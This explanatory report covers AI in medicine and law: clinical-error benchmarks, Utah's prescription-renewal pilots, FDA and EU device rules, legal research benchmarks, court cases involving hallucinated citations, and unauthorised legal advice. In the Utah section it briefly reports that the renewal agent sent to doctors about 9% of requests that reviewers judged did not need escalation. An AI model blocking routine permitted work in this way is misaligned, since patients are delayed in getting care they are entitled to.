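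A harmful recommendation can look reasonable because it includes precautions. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion, preventive drugs and checks every 15 minutes. Her reaction had been severe enough that routine treatment should have stopped.

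To compare systems, Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two whose omission could cause moderate harm and four with only mild consequences. The total weight is

24 + (2 × 8) + (4 × 1) = 44.

A plan that leaves out only the most important action includes six of the seven actions (86%) but only 20/44 of the total weight (45%). An unweighted checklist would therefore make the plan look much safer than it is.

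These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete, so they are not rates of actual injury. The automatic grader also often counted an omission when a model implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Counselling and follow-up are routine, so NOHARM gives only limited support to the claim that unfamiliar cases explain medical errors.

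The grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, probably largely because the list of rated actions specifies exactly what to look for. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which different AI judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, although each judge was self-consistent. If a clinic simply asks a model how harmful an answer is, the score may depend mainly on which model it asks.

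Having a second model review the advice sometimes helped. Reviewer models from a different company scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher overall on NOHARM than models that reviewed their own work. The gain depended on a strong model making the final revision, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

### Evidence that the tools help

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda first tried reminders based on fixed decision trees, but these could not handle the variety of situations its clinicians faced. Its later tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes, but the clinician still makes every decision.

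Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These are relative reductions, so if 100 in every 1,000 visits had contained a diagnostic error without the tool, it would have prevented about 16 of those errors. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the tool improved clinicians' decisions, but much weaker evidence that it improved patients' health.

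Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with conventional reference sources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. The physicians did better with access to AI, but still worse than leading models working alone.

The chat records help explain why. Physicians who used AI sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Their plans combined with all of GPT-5.4's recommendations would have scored higher than either alone, so the physicians contributed something the model had missed. The comparison favours models in one respect, because the scoring rewards complete written plans and a busy doctor may not write down every routine step.

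*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar pattern with GPT-4. Access to the model made little difference to doctors' diagnostic scores, although GPT-4 on its own scored well above the doctors. Doctors can also accept wrong advice, so following a model more often would not always help them.

### Why exam scores and trial results diverge

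The gap can be even larger when patients use the model themselves. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. Participants often gave the model incomplete information and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion.

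An exam question supplies the relevant facts and ends when the model answers. In a clinic, someone has to obtain the facts and then act on the advice. Suppose a patient mentions the crucial symptom 60% of the time, the model gives the right advice in 95% of those cases, and the patient follows it 70% of the time. The whole process succeeds in

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 40%

of cases. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% would add less than two percentage points. Better questions from the model could add far more, but most exams do not test whether a model asks any.

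Trials can also turn out better than exam scores would suggest. Clinicians forget things, especially when busy, and a model can catch some of those lapses even if it could not safely treat the patient alone. The Nairobi result is therefore compatible with NOHARM's finding that models leave out important actions, because the clinician and the model can each catch some of the other's omissions, which is not possible when an agent acts alone.

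### Utah's prescription agent

Doctronic's agent in Utah is meant to remove the doctor, in stages, from routine decisions. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company lists several reasons for escalating a case to a doctor, including a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information and signs of a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it to one of the company's physicians. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

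The agent also asks whether the patient has had the necessary lab tests, but the workflow in the agreement has no step for retrieving the results. A patient on apixaban could truthfully say that he had a kidney test last month without knowing that the result meant he needed a different dose.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised this kind of risk in its April letter calling for the pilot's suspension. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who skip it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This would be an error of omission that might never appear in a safety report because nothing dramatic happens.

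The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said this was mainly because a physician still approved every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection is strongest for the later phases, when the patient receives the drug before any doctor looks at the case.

#### What the results measure

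In early results, physicians agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations to renew. However, according to Fierce Healthcare, they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask an important question, the reviewer might not notice. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This agreement doesn't rule out errors, because the doctors and the agent could all be relying on the same incomplete history.

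The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The agent was more cautious than its reviewers, who considered its escalations unnecessary in about 9% of all requests.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Eliminating every unnecessary escalation would raise approvals from 72% to about 81%. But a less cautious agent might also approve some renewals that it now rightly sends to a doctor, so the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe the system in use.

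The state has since tightened the conditions for moving to the second phase. The company originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, an average of just over one for each of the 192 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medicines now needs its own 250, and that the office must still approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative that is used in some headache pills and can cause dependence.

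Under the new rule, hundreds of easy renewals for allergy tablets don't count as evidence about heart drugs. But 250 renewals without a severe error would show only that the severe error rate in that group is probably below 1.2%. That may be plenty of evidence for vitamins, but a severe error in one out of 100 renewals for blood thinners would be alarming.

#### Who answers for a mistake

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that when the pilot began, the health law scholar Michelle Mello pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. Utah now forbids companies in its pilots to disclaim liability broadly and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own funds. Patients can still sue, but Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for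 AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether a company would bear the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the state says in its public guidance that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". In the agreement, however, the state promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who merely lends a name to the agent's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can therefore hold that physician responsible in court, but the risk of losing a licence gives the physician little reason to check the agent's work.

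The agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. By then Utah had approved other pilots, including one that goes further by letting an agent issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes this agent, which comes from Nolla Health and prescribes acne creams. For the first 100 patients, doctors approve prescriptions before the agent issues them. For the next 500, they review prescriptions daily after the agent has issued them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

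Nolla's agent can choose only from treatments that the company has approved in advance, and the state bars it from prescribing pills or treating severe acne or pregnant patients. Like a payment cap in a bank, these limits restrict the damage whatever the agent concludes. If a patient had a severe reaction, the company would also have to tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors. Even with these limits, the agent could mistake another skin condition for acne.

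### Which tools the FDA reviews

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is an open question whether the Nolla pilot's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before launch.

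In US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. To qualify, a tool must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, and not a patient, in making a decision.
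- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version had treated tools that gave one specific recommendation as devices. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

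The fourth condition helps doctors catch errors of commission, because a doctor who sees "start drug X" can look up the guideline behind it. But a tool gives no reasons for a test it never mentions, and NOHARM suggests that most of the severe errors are omissions like this. Doctors could find them only by working through the case themselves, which removes much of the tool's convenience.

| Use | Does the FDA normally review it? | Main reason |
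|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | Yes | It analyses medical images |
| A tool that suggests treatments to a doctor and shows its sources | No | The doctor can check the basis |
| A tool that tells emergency staff to act within minutes | Yes | They have no time to check it |
| An app sold to patients to diagnose disease | Yes | The exemption covers only tools for professionals |
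| A general chatbot that people ask about symptoms | No | Its maker does not offer it for diagnosis |
| Utah's prescription agents | Unresolved | The state treats them as a matter of professional licensing |

General chatbots are the largest regulatory gap. Because the law depends on what the maker intends, a company can usually avoid review by stating that its product is not for diagnosis or treatment, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Health. People with symptoms use chatbots anyway. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patient questions unsafe. Reviewing every general-purpose model as a medical device would be a huge task, and it could deprive people without a doctor of useful information. But a health service that reads users' medical records and advises them how urgently they need care is more like a clinic than a source of general information.

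### Testing before and after release

#### Change control plans

A medical device normally needs new FDA clearance or approval after a major change. For AI devices, the agency can approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks could follow. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

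If Doctronic's agent were a device with such a plan, the plan might allow the company to lower the threshold for renewing allergy drugs, provided the new version passed a test on 1,000 stored cases. Replacing the underlying language model would be harder to cover in the plan, because it could change the agent's questions, its reading of labels and its caution at once, and nobody could list every effect in advance.

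#### Silent trials and local validation

In a silent trial, a hospital runs an AI system on current patients without showing the output to the staff treating them. Investigators later compare the output with the staff's decisions and the patients' outcomes. The system therefore cannot harm patients or influence the decisions it is compared with. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, by contrast, physicians see the agent's recommendation before they judge it, which could make them more likely to agree.

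Suppose a clinic silently tests a prescription-renewal agent on 5,000 requests, 400 of them from patients with kidney disease. The agent would have renewed 40 prescriptions that doctors rightly changed or stopped, 30 of them for the kidney patients. The error rate is 0.8% overall, but 7.5% among patients with kidney disease and about 0.2% among everyone else.

Silent trials work less well for agents that interview patients, because an agent that cannot ask its own questions is tested only on how it interprets answers that someone else obtained. The clinic could instead let the agent conduct the interview, then have a doctor who has not seen its conclusion take a separate history. This costs more, but it is one of the few ways to discover what the agent failed to ask.

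A hospital also needs to validate a tool on its own patients, because good results elsewhere may not carry over. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospital, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used conventional statistical model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, while the developer had reported at least 0.76.

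#### Reporting harm

In the US, medical device makers must generally report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning that their product may have caused it. The device rules place no equivalent duty on makers of exempt decision support tools or general chatbots. If a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to rest at home, the hospital may record the heart attack and never learn about the advice.

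Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report only harm of which the company "becomes aware". A patient who bleeds three weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital with no connection to Doctronic. The absence of serious incidents in the state's early update is therefore encouraging but limited evidence of safety. The state could look for missed cases by comparing the list of renewals with hospital records.

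### Medical devices in Europe

EU device law also depends on the maker's intended purpose, so a general chatbot can escape review there too. But the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for tools whose basis a doctor can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess the manufacturer before it can sell the product. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. A tool that suggests treatments to doctors could therefore be sold in the US without review but need an outside assessment in the EU, where the AI Act adds further duties for many such devices. In most cases, European manufacturers must also report a serious incident within 15 days, half the usual US limit.

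## Law: research, court filings and advice

The best-known AI error in law is citing a court decision that doesn't exist. It is also among the easiest to catch, because anyone can look up the citation. In the 2026 tests of legal agents, the more common failures were omissions like those in medicine. The answers cited real law and read well, but left out an exception or a decision that a correct answer needs.

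### From a question to a filing

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample question about a Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight. The company chose two trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company then bought the trailers and leased them to the hauler for five years at $2,200 a month each. The cooling units failed after four months, and the manufacturer went bankrupt without honouring its warranty. The hauler has stopped paying and wants to know whether it is allowed to.

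An agent first has to work out which jurisdiction's law applies. Both parties to the lease are Virginia companies, so Virginia law probably applies unless the lease names another state. The agent then searches for statutes and court decisions. Virginia's statute on leases follows a model law that most other states have adopted, with local changes, so the search will return many decisions from other states.

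By reading the statute, the agent can find a special rule for a "finance lease", in which the lessor only supplies the money. It must then compare the facts with the definition. The hauler chose the trailers itself and received a copy of the purchase contract before it signed, so the lease qualifies. Under the rule, the hauler's promise to pay became irrevocable when it accepted the trailers. The hauler must keep paying, and its claim is against the bankrupt manufacturer.

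The agent can turn this research into a court filing, which an opponent and a judge will read, or into advice that only the client sees. An agent that missed the finance-lease rule might give the hauler the plausible but wrong advice that nobody has to pay for trailers that don't work. If the hauler then stopped paying, it would default on a lease with a total rent of $264,000.

### Four kinds of citation error

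| Error | Example in the trailer case | Does looking up the citation catch it? | What else can catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A Virginia decision that no court issued | Yes | |
| Real case misdescribed | A decision about a family's car lease, cited as a rule for business leases | No | Reading the decision |
| Overruled law | A decision that a higher court later rejected | No | A citator, which lists how later courts treated a decision |
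| Wrong jurisdiction | A Texas decision presented as binding in Virginia | Only if the reader checks which court decided it | Knowing which courts bind which |

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free citation lookup service from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit. The version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. It does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Commercial citators can show that a later court overturned a decision, but they require a subscription. The Free Law Project is still building a free citator.

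Checks for errors of jurisdiction are harder to automate because lawyers often have good reason to cite decisions from other states. A Virginia judge may find a Texas decision on the same model law persuasive, but it would be an error to tell the judge or the client that Virginia courts have to follow it.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a court filing that shows why checking that cited cases exist is not enough. The cases were all real, but a lawyer learned that the quotations in the filing did not exist. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer headed the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and over 200 trained staff. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not punish the firm.

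None of these checks can find a missing authority or argument. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Catching these errors requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

### Research tools and agents since the Stanford study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford ran the first well-known test of commercial legal research tools in 2024, published in a journal in 2025 as *Hallucination-Free?*. The tools searched a legal database before answering, which was supposed to prevent invented citations, but they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it, so the figure covers much more than invented cases.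 UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes this range, but the products tested are now two years old.

Newer tests instead check whether the whole answer is right. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the 413 questions in Legal Research Bench, using new fact patterns so that models could not rely on memorised answers. The agents can search the web and a database of court decisions. To pass, an answer must contain every point on that question's list, which has nine points on average, and its cited sources must check out.

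Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gave passing answers to 42.9% of the questions, although it earned 85.4% of the available points. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers lacked at least one of the most important points, such as the central legal conclusion. Only 4.3% contained every required point but failed because of a bad source.

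Search made a large difference. Without any tools, Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 8.7%. But the models that searched most were not the most accurate. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and had a pass rate of 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 29 calls per question.

Scores have risen since, and by 5 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the live ranking in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%. It passed 116 of the 208 questions in the test set, one more than each of the three models tied for second. GPT-6 Astra, which led both finance benchmarks discussed earlier, passed only 39.42% of them, so a buyer can't assume that a good financial agent is also a good legal one.

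#### Changed law and conflicting law

In the benchmark study by Drozdov and colleagues, agents passed 28.7% of questions about whether a rule is still good law, close to their overall rate of 27.2%. This is some evidence that outdated knowledge is not their main problem, since it should make them do worse on such questions. An agent that can search can look up the current rule. Instructing the agents to answer as of a stated date whenever the law might change may also have helped.

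Agents had more trouble when they had to combine or reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting decisions or the laws of two states. Their pass rate was 20.4% on these questions and 29.9% on the rest. The gap narrowed but remained after the researchers controlled for the number of required points and sources. This looks more like a weakness in reasoning than a lack of information. The study did not measure whether agents were less confident in their wrong answers. It also did not measure consistency, because it ran each question only once per model.

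Legal Research Bench has no score for lawyers, so its low scores do not show that lawyers would do better. An earlier Vals AI study compared ChatGPT and three legal products with lawyers doing research by traditional means. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, all four products were at least as accurate as the lawyers. However, Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published* notes that key vendors did not take part. A language model grades the answers in Legal Research Bench. It agreed with the majority of a panel of attorneys on 86.7% of complete answers, about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another.

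#### Whole pieces of legal work

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests long tasks, such as reviewing a set of contracts before a company is sold and writing a report for the deal team. It gives no partial credit because, as LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains, a memo that catches eight of ten serious risks is not 80% useful when either of the two it misses could ruin the deal. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that leading models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in the first results, which Harvey released in May 2026.

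The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version with 120 private tasks. It gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, a statement that conflicts with the source documents and would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The results in its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* include the following.

| Agent | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
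|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of the four but made more than 50 times as many material hallucinations as Astra for Law, OpenAI's legal agent. A law firm that compared them only on completeness would choose Muse Spark, whose work needs much more checking than Astra's.

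Vals AI runs the same benchmark on the criteria alone. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon led in November with 27.08% of tasks, although it met 96.3% of the criteria. The two figures are compatible because each task has so many criteria. Harvey's public tasks have about 62 each. If private tasks are similar and an agent meets each criterion independently with a probability of 96.3%, it completes a whole task

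0.963⁶² ≈ 10%

of the time. The actual rate is higher, so the agent's errors must be concentrated in some of the tasks. A firm could save a lot of checking if it knew in advance which ones.

Harvey has also designed contract negotiations that test whether an agent stays within its authority. According to *Legal Agent Benchmark In-House Contracting*, the agent should keep negotiating over service credits, reject a clearly unacceptable termination clause, and refer a persistent dispute over governing law to a person. Most other legal benchmarks never reward an agent for referring a question to someone else.

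### Charlotin's database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) explains that, with a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough.

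The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October, or about 68%, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026). Its share is high partly because court records are easier to obtain there. Canada and Australia came next in June, with 173 and 74 cases, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) lists invented citations as the most common problem, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

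The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The latest figures will probably rise as older decisions are added. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it listed for the whole quarter so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and he doubts that hallucinations are a major problem. More careful lawyers, or judges who no longer bother to write about fake citations, could also explain the decline.

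#### Why the count is biased

The opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes in a court filing, and a judge reads it too. Nobody has the same reason to check a contract that both sides are happy to sign, or a letter advising a client not to sue.

Suppose agents make a serious mistake in 2% of 10,000 court filings and 2% of 10,000 contracts, or 200 in each group. If opponents and judges find 80% of the mistakes in the filings, 160 are discovered within weeks. If only 5% of the faulty contracts ever lead to a dispute, 10 mistakes are discovered, perhaps years later. Filings would then look 16 times as risky as contracts, although the error rates are the same. Charlotin's database would not include even the 10 discovered contract mistakes unless someone also relied on invented material in court.

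Charlotin's database is biased towards obvious errors, because a judge can discover in a minute that a case does not exist but has to read a real one to see that a lawyer misdescribed it. The database therefore can't show how often agents give bad legal advice, though Charlotin may be right that invented citations are rare relative to the number of filings.

British counts also depend heavily on the definition. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had collected 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, but that count includes undisclosed AI use as well as invented law, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of those cases, a dispute over $21 million between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied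 on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

#### Errors by judges and police

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case misquoted real decisions and misstated their outcomes. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi named the wrong parties and misquoted a state law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the search tool Perplexity. Both judges had issued the drafts without their usual review.

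The lawyers in these cases found the errors because they knew the record and had a reason to read closely. A person without a lawyer might have accepted the ruling. The duties that apply to filings don't cover judges' own opinions, and US law has no equivalent of the EU AI Act's high-risk category for tools that help judges apply the law.

Police can misuse AI even when the model makes no error. In an English assault case that Bot Mutiny describes, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. A victim's statement is supposed to be in the victim's own words, so Copilot's version was unreliable even if it invented no facts. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but let the four-year sentence stand.

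### The lawyer's duty to check

The legal profession relies on a named person being responsible for each document. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In 2023, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" as Hicks recounts, when he sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

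The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' general duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tool's limits, protect clients' confidential information and check the output. Under the opinion, how much they must check depends on the tool and the task, so a list of ideas for a meeting needs less checking than a brief. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

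In June 2025, the High Court in England dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. It also held that guidance alone was not enough and called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

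Some US judges order lawyers to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure helps the court decide which filings to read more carefully, but it does not correct errors. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 state court rule that goes further, requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that training and orders have not ended the problem.

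#### Sanctions and malpractice claims

Courts have a wide range of sanctions. Charlotin lists warnings, orders to explain the error and referrals to the bar. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a lawyer from the case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In December 2025 a court in Mississippi disqualified the lawyers in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, fined them and ordered an audit of all their past filings. Charlotin records that the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, despite training. The audit is unusual because it can uncover errors that nobody had noticed.

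A client who loses money because of a lawyer's mistake can sue for malpractice, but clients who never learn that the advice was wrong don't sue. A client who does sue generally has to prove that the lawyer was careless and that the case would otherwise have gone better, so the court may have to decide how the original case should have ended.

Most of these measures take effect after the error. The prospect of a sanction makes some lawyers check before they file, but nobody can count the mistakes this prevents. Companies in the US and England can sell a legal research agent without a regulator's approval, whereas the FDA must approve some medical software before it is sold. The SRA examined Garfield.Law before authorising it to open as a law firm, but a company that sells the same kind of software to existing firms needs no such authorisation.

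The argument for this approach is reasonable. The FDA exempts medical tools if a professional can check the basis for their recommendations, and a lawyer can check a citation much more easily than a doctor can check a diagnosis. Courts also let parties correct many mistakes. The argument is much weaker for private advice and for people without lawyers, because a person with legal training may never check the work.

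### AI output as evidence

US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert who relies on an AI tool to show that the method is reliable. But a non-expert witness may be able to report what an AI concluded without meeting that test. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no rule directly prevents.

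In August 2025, a committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that prosecutors were already using such evidence.

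The committee met in May 2026 and did not recommend adopting the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair (Furman, 2026), sets out a revised draft for further study. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. The party offering the evidence would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That party would also have to notify the other side.

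One worry was that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In an article summarised by Legal Theory Blog, Jeffrey Bellin proposes instead to extend to AI statements the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. According to Furman's report, the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But Bellin argues that the hearsay rule and its exceptions are well suited to sorting AI statements courts should admit from those they should exclude.

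Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years, even if the committee revived it. The committee scheduled a symposium on the draft for October, but by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. For now, judges have to use their general powers to exclude unreliable AI evidence.

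### Advice for people without a lawyer

US states forbid people from practising law without a licence. Each state defines practice in its own way, but applying the law to a particular person's situation usually counts, while publishing general information does not. So a website may explain how eviction works, but an agent that reads a tenant's lease, picks a defence and drafts the answer to the landlord's lawsuit is doing work reserved for lawyers.

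Legislators wrote most rules against practising law without a licence with people in mind, and courts have not settled how they apply to AI agents. Since 1999, Texas has excluded software from its definition of practising law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. As with chatbots that give medical advice, a disclaimer can matter more than what the product does. In New York, the non-profit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers without law degrees to advise people sued over debts. A federal judge stopped the state from enforcing its rules against the programme in 2022, but an appeals court threw out that order in September 2025 and sent the case back. A ruling for Upsolve would also help companies that want to offer legal agents, even though the case concerns human advisers.

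Consumer law can penalize companies that exaggerate the quality of their services, but it doesn't require evidence from companies that make no claims about quality. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The order bars DoNotPay from claiming that it does unless the company has evidence.

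The rules differ in England, where anyone may give legal advice but only authorised people and firms may conduct a lawsuit for someone else. A general chatbot can therefore advise an English tenant without authorisation, while Garfield.Law needed the Solicitors Regulation Authority's permission to run debt claims.

#### The case for legal agents

For many people, the alternative to an agent is having no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that more than 70% of US debt collection lawsuits ended in a default judgment, usually because the person sued never responded. An agent that only filed a simple answer on time could save some of these defendants from paying debts they don't owe.

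On this view, rules that forbid imperfect help prevent bad advice but leave people with no advice at all. A tenant who needs the right form and the deadline also has an easier question than those in Legal Research Bench, so the research scores are less discouraging than they look.

#### Objections

Agents do worst in family law, where many people have no lawyer. In Vals AI's ranking, models passed an average of 15.9% of family law questions, compared with 48.8% of health law questions. The best model passed 45.5% of the family law questions, though the test set has only 22 of them. A parent who loses contact with a child because of bad advice may not be able to restore it later.

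Bad advice can also be worse than none. In some states, a small payment on a debt that is too old for a lawsuit restarts the period in which the creditor can sue. Someone who makes a goodwill payment at an agent's suggestion could then lose in court, when they would have been safe if they had ignored the debt.

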